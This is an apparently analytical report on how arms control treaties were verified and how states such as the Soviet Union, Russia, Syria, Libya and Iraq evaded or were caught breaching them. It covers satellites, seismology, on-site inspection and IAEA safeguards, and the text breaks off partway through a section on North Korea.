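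Cameras can't see through cloud or roofs. No satellite could count spare missiles in a warehouse or the warheads under a missile's nose cone. A cruise missile built to hit a ship 300 miles away with ordinary explosives looked the same from space as one that could carry a nuclear warhead 3,000 miles.

Negotiators therefore limited things that satellites could count. The SALT I accords of 1972 consisted of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and a five-year agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. A launcher is a silo or a submarine's missile tube, which is large and hard to move. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries later fitted several to each missile. SALT II, signed in 1979, partly addressed this with a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them,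 whatever it carried.

Both SALT I accords banned interference and concealment, so a government could not blind a satellite or cover its silos, but it could keep building submarines indoors if it already did so. SALT II also banned encoding telemetry when this would impede verification. The wording was open to dispute, and the Soviet Union encoded many of its signals.

The encoding made it harder to settle a dispute over the SS-25 missile. SALT II allowed each side one new type of long-range land-based missile, and the Soviet Union had already declared a different missile as its new type. Moscow called the SS-25 a modified version of an old missile. Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, notes that the US government still listed the SS-25 as a clear violation in 1993. SALT II never entered into force, so the charge is that Moscow broke a political promise.

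Negotiators knew they would miss some cheating. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that the standard was to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. Either side could raise complaints in a joint commission.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty let each country defend two areas against missiles, a limit lowered to one in 1974. Large early-warning radars might also help direct a nationwide defence. The treaty therefore required new ones to be on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they could not track missiles over the interior.

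The Soviet warning network had a gap in the north-east. A legal site, such as Norilsk in the far north, would have meant building in harsh weather with no infrastructure nearby. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), which draws on a book by two Soviet arms control experts, says that defence minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose a cheaper inland site near Krasnoyarsk. Their cover story was that the radar would track objects in space.

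American analysts found the radar on satellite photographs in July 1983. The site was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border, and one of its two buildings was to be 86 metres high. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report that the CIA later released, compared the radar with similar ones and estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years before the discovery. The Los Angeles Times attributed the delay in finding such a large structure to cloud and the long Arctic night.

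American officials said publicly that the radar could direct a missile defence. The secret report concluded that it was for early warning, because its antennas sloped at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet warning radars, while the antennas of the radars that directed Moscow's missile defence sloped at 25 degrees. In either case, the radar's location and the direction it faced violated the treaty.

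The United States raised the matter in the joint commission in 1983 and made the accusation public in January 1984. Podvig and Woolf point out that the accusation suited President Reagan, who had recently announced a missile defence programme that was itself incompatible with the treaty. The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. But in December 1986 a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, acknowledged in an internal note that the Krasnoyarsk radar contradicted the treaty.

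The Soviet explanation became harder to defend in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that in April a Swedish company released a commercial satellite photograph that appeared to confirm the American charge. Three members of the US Congress then visited the site. They thought the radar was unsuited to directing a missile defence, but agreed that its position broke the treaty and doubted it would be much use for tracking objects in space.

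In July 1988 the Soviet government offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, but it still denied any violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The Americans insisted that it dismantle the radar without conditions, and warned that the Senate might otherwise reject START, the treaty on long-range weapons that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed unconditionally to dismantle the radar, which had never operated. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that dismantling began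 around May 1990.

If construction began in early 1981, detection took about three years. If it began in 1979, as the newspaper's account of Shevardnadze's speech suggests, detection took closer to five. Both are much shorter than the almost nine years that passed before Washington formally accused Moscow over its biological weapons. The photographs established where the radar stood, but Moscow admitted the violation only because Gorbachev was interested in START.

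### Counting inspections before there were any

Nuclear tests can also be detected from abroad, but underground tests are harder to identify. An explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock and sends out mainly compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves. Seismologists use this difference, along with the event's depth and location, to decide what caused it.

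In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, so a ban on all tests seemed to require visits to suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The governments also disagreed about how inspectors would work. They never reached an agreement on inspections, and that year's Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground tests legal.

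Soviet officials feared that inspectors would be spies. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* considers that fear partly justified, but questions how much the Americans wanted inspections on their own soil. William Colby, a former CIA director, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would welcome Soviet colonels in its secret workshops.

### How a mistake about rock became a charge of cheating

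The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, so the two sides had to measure explosions as well as detect them. Seismologists first convert the size of the compression waves into a magnitude, m, and then into a yield, using a formula based on tests of known size. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large explosions in Nevada:

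log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25m − 4.95.

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. For that magnitude, the formula gives a yield of 10 to the power 2.8, or about 630 kilotons, which is more than four times the limit.

But the formula works only for Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on cold, old rock that transmits the waves well. An explosion there produces a higher magnitude than an equal explosion in Nevada, so analysts must subtract a correction before using the formula.

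| Correction | Magnitude used | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | About 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the US government's figure from 1977 | 6.0 | About 355 kilotons |
| 0.45, the measured difference for Semipalatinsk | 5.75 | About 173 kilotons |

Evernden and Marsh write that American officials rejected any correction until 1977 and then adopted one that was too small, without explaining why. Surface waves, which are hardly affected by the difference in deep rock, gave an independent check and also indicated much lower yields. The estimate of 173 kilotons is still above the limit, but seismologists at the time expected errors of a factor of 1.5 or more. The same methods put about as many American tests as Soviet tests above 150 kilotons.

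The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that tests at one site could be compared with one another even if nobody knew the right correction, and that the pattern at Semipalatinsk strongly suggested cheating. Such a comparison can show which tests were largest, but without the correction it can't show whether the largest exceeded 150 kilotons.

Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department in 1987, recalls that six American agencies split evenly. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a violation was probable, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary's office did. Reagan agreed with the second group and called a violation "likely". Hafemeister believes that politics influenced the decision, because Gorbachev was pressing for a complete test ban and accusing the Soviets of a violation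 made the ban easier to resist.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The American team lowered a cable into a hole beside the bomb, where the shock wave crushed it. The speed of the crushing gave the yield without any assumption about the rock between Kazakhstan and a distant seismograph. This single visit helped correct the interpretation of years of remote readings, and the US government withdrew its charge in 1990.

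### Faint signals

Some events are too small or too brief to identify with remote instruments. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. A White House panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion and might have come from a small meteoroid hitting the satellite. Several American intelligence agencies disagreed, and many analysts suspect an Israeli test, perhaps with South African help. Both countries belonged to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so a test by either would have broken it, but the United States never formally accused anyone.

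Detection has improved since then. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans every nuclear explosion, has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates. According to Baker, the network has about 300 stations, which record sound and seismic waves and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which yielded less than one kiloton. A station in Canada later picked up radioactive gas from that test, but the network found none after the second. North Korea had not signed the treaty, and it announced its tests, so these detections are weak evidence of how well the network would find a test that a government tried to hide.

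A government could muffle a small explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity, which can reduce some of the seismic waves by a factor of up to 70. Sensitive instruments also detect more harmless events, which can be mistaken for tests. In 1997 a small earthquake near Russia's Arctic test site led to American charges of cheating (Sykes, *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*).

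Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia of conducting nuclear tests with very small yields. Russia says it conducts only "subcritical" tests, in which the nuclear material never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction. Nukewatch's *Will the Trump administration’s accusations doom the nuclear test ban treaty?* notes that outsiders can hardly tell the two kinds of test apart without people at the site, and that many independent analysts therefore doubt the American claim.

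In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The head of the organisation that runs the network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. One station had recorded two tiny tremors 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak to show what caused them. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and the Americans alleged that China had prepared tests in the hundreds of tonnes, which is near or below that limit.

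| Case | Breach began | Became known | How | Evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Krasnoyarsk radar | 1979–81 | January 1984 | Satellite photographs | Established | Admission in 1989; dismantled from 1990 |
| Soviet Union, SS-25 (political promise) | 1983 | January 1984 | Monitoring of missile tests | Alleged | Missile stayed in service |
| Soviet Union, tests above 150 kilotons | No date | By the mid-1980s | Seismographs | Disputed | Charge withdrawn in 1990 |
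| Unknown state, Vela flash | September 1979, if it was a test | October 1979 | Satellite sensors | Disputed | No formal accusation |
| Russia, low-yield tests (political promise) | No public date | 2019 | American intelligence | Alleged | Russian denial |
| China, low-yield test (political promise) | June 2020, if the charge is right | February 2026 | American intelligence; seismic data | Alleged | Chinese denial |

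Baker finds no clear violation of any test ban. A government would have little hope of hiding a large test, which probably explains much of this record. The record is less reassuring about very small tests, which are harder to detect.

### What inspectors added

START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, provided for checks on what satellites could not show. The United States and Russia gave each other lists of their long-range weapons and where they kept them, and exchanged recordings of missile telemetry. Inspectors compared the lists with what they found at the bases. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, while New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads actually fitted.

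When New START inspectors arrived at a missile base, they received the declared number of warheads on each deployed missile and chose one missile to examine. Their hosts opened its front end and covered the contents to hide the design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. Each missile also had its own identification number, so inspectors could check whether it was where the other side had said.

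The treaty allowed ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. If one missile in ten carried extra warheads and each inspection examined one missile at random, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, in a year and about 96 per cent over three years. If only one missile in a hundred were overloaded, the chance in a year would fall to about 10 per cent, but so few extra warheads would hardly change the military balance. A small sample was therefore enough to meet the negotiators' standard.

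The commissions could also prevent a dispute if both governments wanted to. START I barred Russia from putting more warheads on an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally have counted as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of additional warheads. Washington apparently decided not to pursue it, and the commission agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the new missile's container so that inspectors could tell the two apart. A count of violations therefore depends partly on what the other side chooses to complain about. The RS-24 appears in no list of violations, although it mattered much more militarily than the Krasnoyarsk radar, which appears in all of them.

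### After the inspectors left

By early 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged more than 25,000 notices about their forces. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume after the pandemic. It suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data, though it promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its data too. Refusing inspectors broke the treaty's rules on verification but not its central limits, so it is not counted here.

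American officials soon said they could no longer determine whether Russia was keeping to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. They thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the time.

Since New START expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia have been free to add warheads to missiles they already have, and neither has a right to inspect the other's missiles. The treaty's bans on interfering with satellites and concealing weapons from them also lapsed, so even counting silos now depends more on each side's restraint.

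## Who violated the chemical weapons and INF treaties despite inspection?

New START inspectors counted weapons at bases that the two governments had declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) also begins with declarations, but it lets a government demand a search of undeclared places too. Syria and Libya still violated it, and Russia very probably did. American officials also concluded that Russia had built a missile banned by the INF Treaty, but inspections under that treaty had ended years earlier.

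### How chemical inspection works

A state joining the CWC has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare the weapons with the declaration, seal the stores and watch while the owner destroys the contents. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia, which had the largest stock, finished destroying it in September 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, both after the final deadline of 2012. The 72,304 tonnes exclude weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items by the end of January 2026.

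Governments also declare civilian plants that make or use chemicals of concern. In 2025 inspectors made 200 visits to such plants in 39 countries. Only 11 visits were to sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals, while 130 were to ordinary factories that a government might be able to convert. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so inspectors visit the average plant about once in 25 years, though they visit riskier ones more often. These visits can't reveal a plant that the government has kept secret.

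A challenge inspection could find the secret plant. After a member requests one and explains its suspicion, the OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it, which takes a three-quarters vote (31 of 41 members). The accused state may cover sensitive equipment. It also gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and up to another 108 hours before it must let the team into the site. A government could therefore have five days to clean a laboratory, although inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site for roughly the last three.

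No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one would have to name a place, which might reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim innocence and might demand an inspection in return. For the deterrence threshold, a right to inspect raises the chance of detection only if a would-be violator thinks someone will use it.

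### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the CWC on 14 September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after the sarin attack near Damascus that August. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics. Ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014, during the civil war, and the OPCW later confirmed that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

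CWC members had given inspectors in Syria the unusual power to visit any site that a member named as part of the programme, without a formal challenge inspection. The inspectors still needed visas and escorts from the government, and safe roads.

In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to check Syria's declaration. The team interviewed Syrian scientists and found traces of nerve agents in some samples from places where Syria had not declared any. The government amended its declaration repeatedly, but its answers often raised new questions. From 2021 it refused a visa to the team's leading technical expert. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 issues raised by the organisation since 2014, only seven of which had been resolved by May 2026.

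Chlorine attacks began in Syria in the spring of 2014. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that any country may own, so supervised destruction could not have removed it. Using it as a weapon, however, breaks the convention's central ban.

### Who carried out the Syrian attacks

At first, OPCW investigators could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW team that could assign blame. It held the Syrian government responsible for three chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people. The sarin contained distinctive impurities that chemists also found in an ingredient Syria had surrendered in 2014. Inspection had failed to prevent the attack, but it helped investigators trace the sarin. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in November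 2017.

No country has a veto at the OPCW, and in June 2018 CWC members voted to give it its own team to identify who carried out chemical attacks. The team has published five reports on seven incidents. It blamed the Syrian air force for six and the Islamic State group for the other, a mustard gas attack. The first report covered three attacks on the village of Ltamenah within a week in March 2017. In two, aircraft dropped sarin bombs, and in the third a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital (Al-Bab, 2020). Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack* (2023) summarises the team's findings on Douma, where two chlorine cylinders killed 43 people in April 2018.

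The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe that something happened, which is a lower standard than a criminal court's. OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) describes it as the usual standard for international fact-finding bodies. Assad's government dismissed the finding about one chlorine attack, on the town of Saraqib, as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

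The United States bombed a Syrian air base in April 2017 and, with Britain and France, struck other sites a year later. The OPCW took longer to penalize Syria. In July 2020 its council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and explain the gaps in its declaration, and Syria did neither. In April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

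### What inspectors found after Assad

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors into places they had been unable to enter. Former weapons scientists gave them more evidence that the old government had not declared the whole chemical weapons programme. The OPCW now has a list of more than 100 locations that may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 that were declared.

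The search has been difficult even with the Syrian government's cooperation. In August 2025, former experts told the inspectors about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The area was too dangerous to visit until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard, where inspectors saw parts that may have come from them. The government opened an investigation.

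In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets in central Syria and near the northern coast. Some of the rockets were the type that carried sarin in the 2013 attack near Damascus, according to UN News' *Syria*. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* adds that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW reported more than 70 bombs and rockets, as well as raw ingredients for sarin, though this account comes only from the Syrian side. Russia's delegate to the Security Council questioned the OPCW's speed in assigning blame and said the organisation had compromised itself long ago.

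In June 2026 Syria added a production facility, two storage sites and some munitions to its declaration. In August it destroyed 42 aerial bombs under OPCW supervision, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. Defence24 points out that the bombs were empty. On 26 November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, according to a state news agency report (Shatta 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

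Inspectors doubted Syria's declaration within months, but they found the hidden bombs only after 12 years and a change of government. The short detection lag is therefore a poor measure of how hard the weapons were to find.

### Libya's hidden shells

Muammar Gaddafi renounced his weapons programmes in December 2003, and Libya joined the CWC early the next year. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, and inspectors began supervising its destruction. But Gaddafi's government had kept back several hundred shells and a few bombs, which held less than two tonnes of agent in total. Nobody outside Libya seems to have known about them until Gaddafi fell. The new government reported them in November 2011, and inspectors confirmed the discovery two months later. The violation is established, and it went undetected for almost eight years.

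### The nerve agent poisonings

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent it had declared. Less than six months later Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. British chemists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret and that Russia had never declared. That summer a British woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same nerve agent.

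OPCW inspectors took their own samples in Salisbury, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The OPCW did not say who was responsible, because Britain had not asked it to. Britain charged three men who it said were Russian military intelligence officers, and in December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denies any involvement. In April 2018 it proposed a joint investigation with Britain, but only six members of the OPCW's council voted for the proposal.

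In August 2020 Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok, and the OPCW confirmed this from samples its own team took in Berlin. The variant was not on the convention's lists, but the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical to harm people. Germany and its allies blamed the Russian state. Russian officials replied that their doctors had found no poison and that Germany was withholding its evidence. In October 2021, 45 countries put formal questions to Russia through the OPCW, and Russia responded mainly with questions of its own.

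The same ban covers the frog toxin that five European governments say killed Navalny in 2024. The OPCW's head told them that it makes no difference whether such a poison comes from an animal or a laboratory. If the governments are right, Russia broke both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions by killing him, though the killing does not count as a new case under either.

No government requested a challenge inspection in Russia after either Novichok poisoning. A government requesting one would have needed to know which laboratory to name, and a laboratory can make enough poison for an assassination without the tanks and stores that a military stockpile requires.

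### Chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine

The CWC lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers may respond before they know which gas it is. The OPCW has visited Ukraine three times to examine evidence of its use. On the second visit, grenades from dugouts near the front line all contained the tear gas CS or traces of it (The Moscow Times, 2025). The OPCW has not determined who used them.

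Ukraine and its allies accuse Russia of using chemical weapons in the war. A Russian marine brigade's social media post in December 2023 supports the accusation, since it said the brigade was dropping gas grenades from drones. In May 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, but none of the OPCW's three reports confirmed this. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that Russian chemical attacks had become widespread, and the Dutch defence minister linked at least three deaths to them. Russia denies the charges and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons. Ukraine says its forces do not use gas grenades.

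The OPCW has confirmed the Novichok in both poisonings and the tear gas in Ukraine, and many governments treat the case against Russia as proven. The grade for Russia's violation of the CWC remains "alleged" until an international body names those responsible. The OPCW's permanent authority to identify attackers covers only Syria, and extending it to Ukraine would take a new decision by its members. Ukraine (2025) has asked for an independent mechanism that could name those responsible.

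The OPCW's staff can't open an investigation on their own, as its head stressed in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). In May 2025 the United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in its civil war, which Sudan denies. By March 2026 no member had sent the OPCW a request with enough evidence for it to act. American officials also accuse Iran and Myanmar of leaving parts of past programmes out of their declarations. Both deny it, and nobody has demanded an inspection in either country.

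### Thirteen years of INF inspections

By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed the 2,692 missiles that the INF Treaty required them to eliminate, and each side's inspectors had watched the other side burn, crush or blow up its missiles. Inspectors could also visit declared bases at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end.

American inspectors kept a permanent watch on a missile plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals. The plant had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. When a vehicle above a certain size left the plant, the inspectors could measure its cargo and X-ray part of the missile. They could also look inside a few containers each year. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on an American plant in Utah.

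In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of detecting a militarily meaningful deployment. Podvig and Woolf note that he credited this partly to the treaty's clear wording. But inspectors could visit only places on an agreed list. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had supplied them without mentioning them in the negotiations, and it argued that they no longer belonged to it. This report does not count the case as a violation because it was partly a dispute about what the treaty covered.

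The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided. The old missiles were gone, and the negotiators had expected satellites and other national technical means to be enough to detect new ones.

### The 9M729 missile

In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described how Russia had tested the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. He said Russia probably began developing it in the mid-2000s and started flight tests later that decade. The INF Treaty allowed countries to test cruise missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, so it could pass for a naval missile. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, so it could pass for a permitted short-range one. Only someone who knew that both sets of tests involved the same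 missile could tell that Russia had a mobile weapon with a forbidden range.

The United States privately raised a suspected violation of the INF Treaty with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused it of one in July 2014, but did not name the missile until late 2017. Russian officials said they did not know which missile the Americans meant, while Washington said it had given them enough detail to identify it. After the United States published the name, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could fly more than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed the launcher and the missile's container to journalists and foreign military officers. American officials did not attend, because seeing the container would not show how far the missile could fly.

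Russia in turn accused the United States of breaking the INF treaty. It said that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, and that American armed drones and the target missiles used in missile defence tests were also violations. The United States answered that the launchers in Romania lacked the necessary software and equipment. Two weeks after the treaty ended, it tested a Tomahawk on land from a launcher of the same family. The test made Russia's complaint about the launchers more plausible but did not show that those in Romania could fire Tomahawks.

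The United States and Russia took their dispute to the INF treaty's joint commission in 2016 and 2017 without resolving it. NATO endorsed the American finding that Russia had violated the treaty in December 2018. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build the same kinds of missile, so Russia's conduct was not their only reason for leaving.

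In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had used the 9M729 against Ukraine. An unnamed senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that Russia had launched it 23 times since August, and that one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. The treaty no longer banned the missile by then. But if the official was right, Russia's stated range of 480 kilometres was false, unless Russia had greatly extended the range since 2019. Without an admission or an international ruling, the violation's grade remains "alleged".

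American intelligence detected the 9M729 violation. Washington has not revealed its decisive evidence, but Coats's account depends on where the launches took place and how far the missiles flew, which satellites and radars can observe. If the tests began in about 2008, as American newspapers reported, detection took about six years. Extending the INF inspections probably would not have shortened that much, because the inspected plant at Votkinsk made ballistic missiles, while a company in Yekaterinburg designed the 9M729.

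### Why inspection missed these violations

| Case | Breach began | Became known | How | Evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, CWC | Late 2013 | 2014 | Inspectors' checks; reports of attacks | Established | Air strikes; loss of vote, 2021–26 |
| Libya, CWC | Early 2004 | November 2011 | Disclosure by a new government | Established | Supervised destruction |
| Russia, CWC (poisonings) | March 2018 at the latest | March 2018 | Victims' samples; British investigation | Alleged | Sanctions; expulsion of diplomats |
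| The same case, Ukraine | No agreed date | By 2023 | Soldiers' accounts; grenades | Alleged | Sanctions |
| Sudan, CWC | 2024 | May 2025 | American intelligence | Alleged | American sanctions |
| Iran, CWC | 1997, on joining | By 2018 | American intelligence | Alleged | No challenge inspection |
| Myanmar, CWC | 2015, on joining | 2019 | American intelligence | Alleged | No challenge inspection |
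| Russia, INF Treaty | About 2008 | July 2014 | American intelligence | Alleged | Treaty ended in 2019 |

In most of these cases, the evidence lay where inspectors had no right to go or where no government had asked them to look. Libya's shells were undeclared, as was the unidentified laboratory that made the Novichok. INF inspections had ended before Russia tested the 9M729. Secret nuclear plants have escaped inspectors in much the same way. In Syria, inspectors had the right to visit suspect sites, but they were working in a war zone and the government obstructed them.

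The hidden stocks that inspectors have found under the CWC are small compared with the stocks they watched governments destroy. Libya kept back less than a tenth of its mustard agent. Nobody can yet say how much Syria hid, but it gave up 1,300 tonnes and afterwards relied mostly on chlorine. No known violation of the CWC approaches the scale of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, which suggests that inspection makes a large programme harder to keep.

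The states most likely to want such a programme may have stayed out of the CWC, which weakens the comparison. North Korea belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, but has never joined the CWC, and South Korea believes the North holds thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. Syria also stayed out until the United States threatened to bomb it.

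## What did nuclear inspectors miss, and what did stronger inspection change?

Nuclear safeguards allow a closer comparison, because inspectors have checked compliance with the same treaty under weaker and then stronger inspection rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while every other member promises never to make them and accepts inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). From the early 1970s, inspectors mainly audited the nuclear material that governments declared. Since the late 1990s, many governments have also let them look beyond what was declared.

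### Two kinds of agreement

The original arrangement, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, works like a financial audit. A government reports how much uranium and plutonium each of its nuclear facilities holds, and inspectors check the figures. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which is set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Baker notes that critics think a bomb could need much less.

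For the most sensitive material, the agency wants at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting such a loss. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with a kilogram of plutonium in each, and a government empties eight of them. Inspectors who open 25 cans at random have about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can. A government could instead take a little from every can, so inspectors also weigh and measure some cans very precisely.

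None of this helps with undeclared sites. According to Baker, the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants. They also doubted that most countries could make bomb material on their own, and thought governments would never accept wider searches. The agency could request a "special inspection" of another location, but it very rarely did.

The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997, was meant to close this gap. Governments that accept it must also report things like uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also ask to swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material almost anywhere else in the country. A government that says it can't provide access must try to satisfy them another way, for example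 by offering access to a neighbouring location.

Even with this wider access, the agency doesn't reach conclusions quickly. Of the 132 states with both agreements in force in 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 had undeclared material.

### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In June 1981 Israel bombed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons. Iraq then began a secret effort to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. Iraq's main method separated the isotopes with huge electromagnets. The United States had used this method during the Second World War but dropped it as inefficient, so foreign intelligence agencies were not looking for it. Iraq later also worked on centrifuges, with help from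 German engineers.

Inspectors went to Tuwaitha about twice a year to count reactor fuel, while Iraqi scientists worked on the secret programme in buildings next door. Their counts of the fuel were accurate, but Iraq had not declared its main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to take highly enriched fuel that inspectors had sealed and quickly build a single bomb. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found it all there. The Gulf War began in January 1991, before Iraq could carry out the plan. No state is known to have come closer to diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a safeguarded facility. The next audit would probably have exposed the theft, but perhaps too late to prevent a bomb.

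After the war, UN inspectors could search anywhere in Iraq. A defector described the electromagnets, and the clothes of Western hostages held at Tuwaitha carried particles of enriched uranium. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks removing the magnets from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment work in July, about nine years after it began, but hid its plan for the reactor fuel until 1995.

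Intelligence agencies had missed most of the programme as well. American planners began the war with two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors eventually identified more than 20. Baker writes that Iraq had nearly made nuclear weapons. Whether this is true depends on which route to a weapon he means, because the electromagnets had produced only small amounts of uranium, far below weapons grade.

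### North Korea's false declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. The next month it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in a single experiment in 1990.

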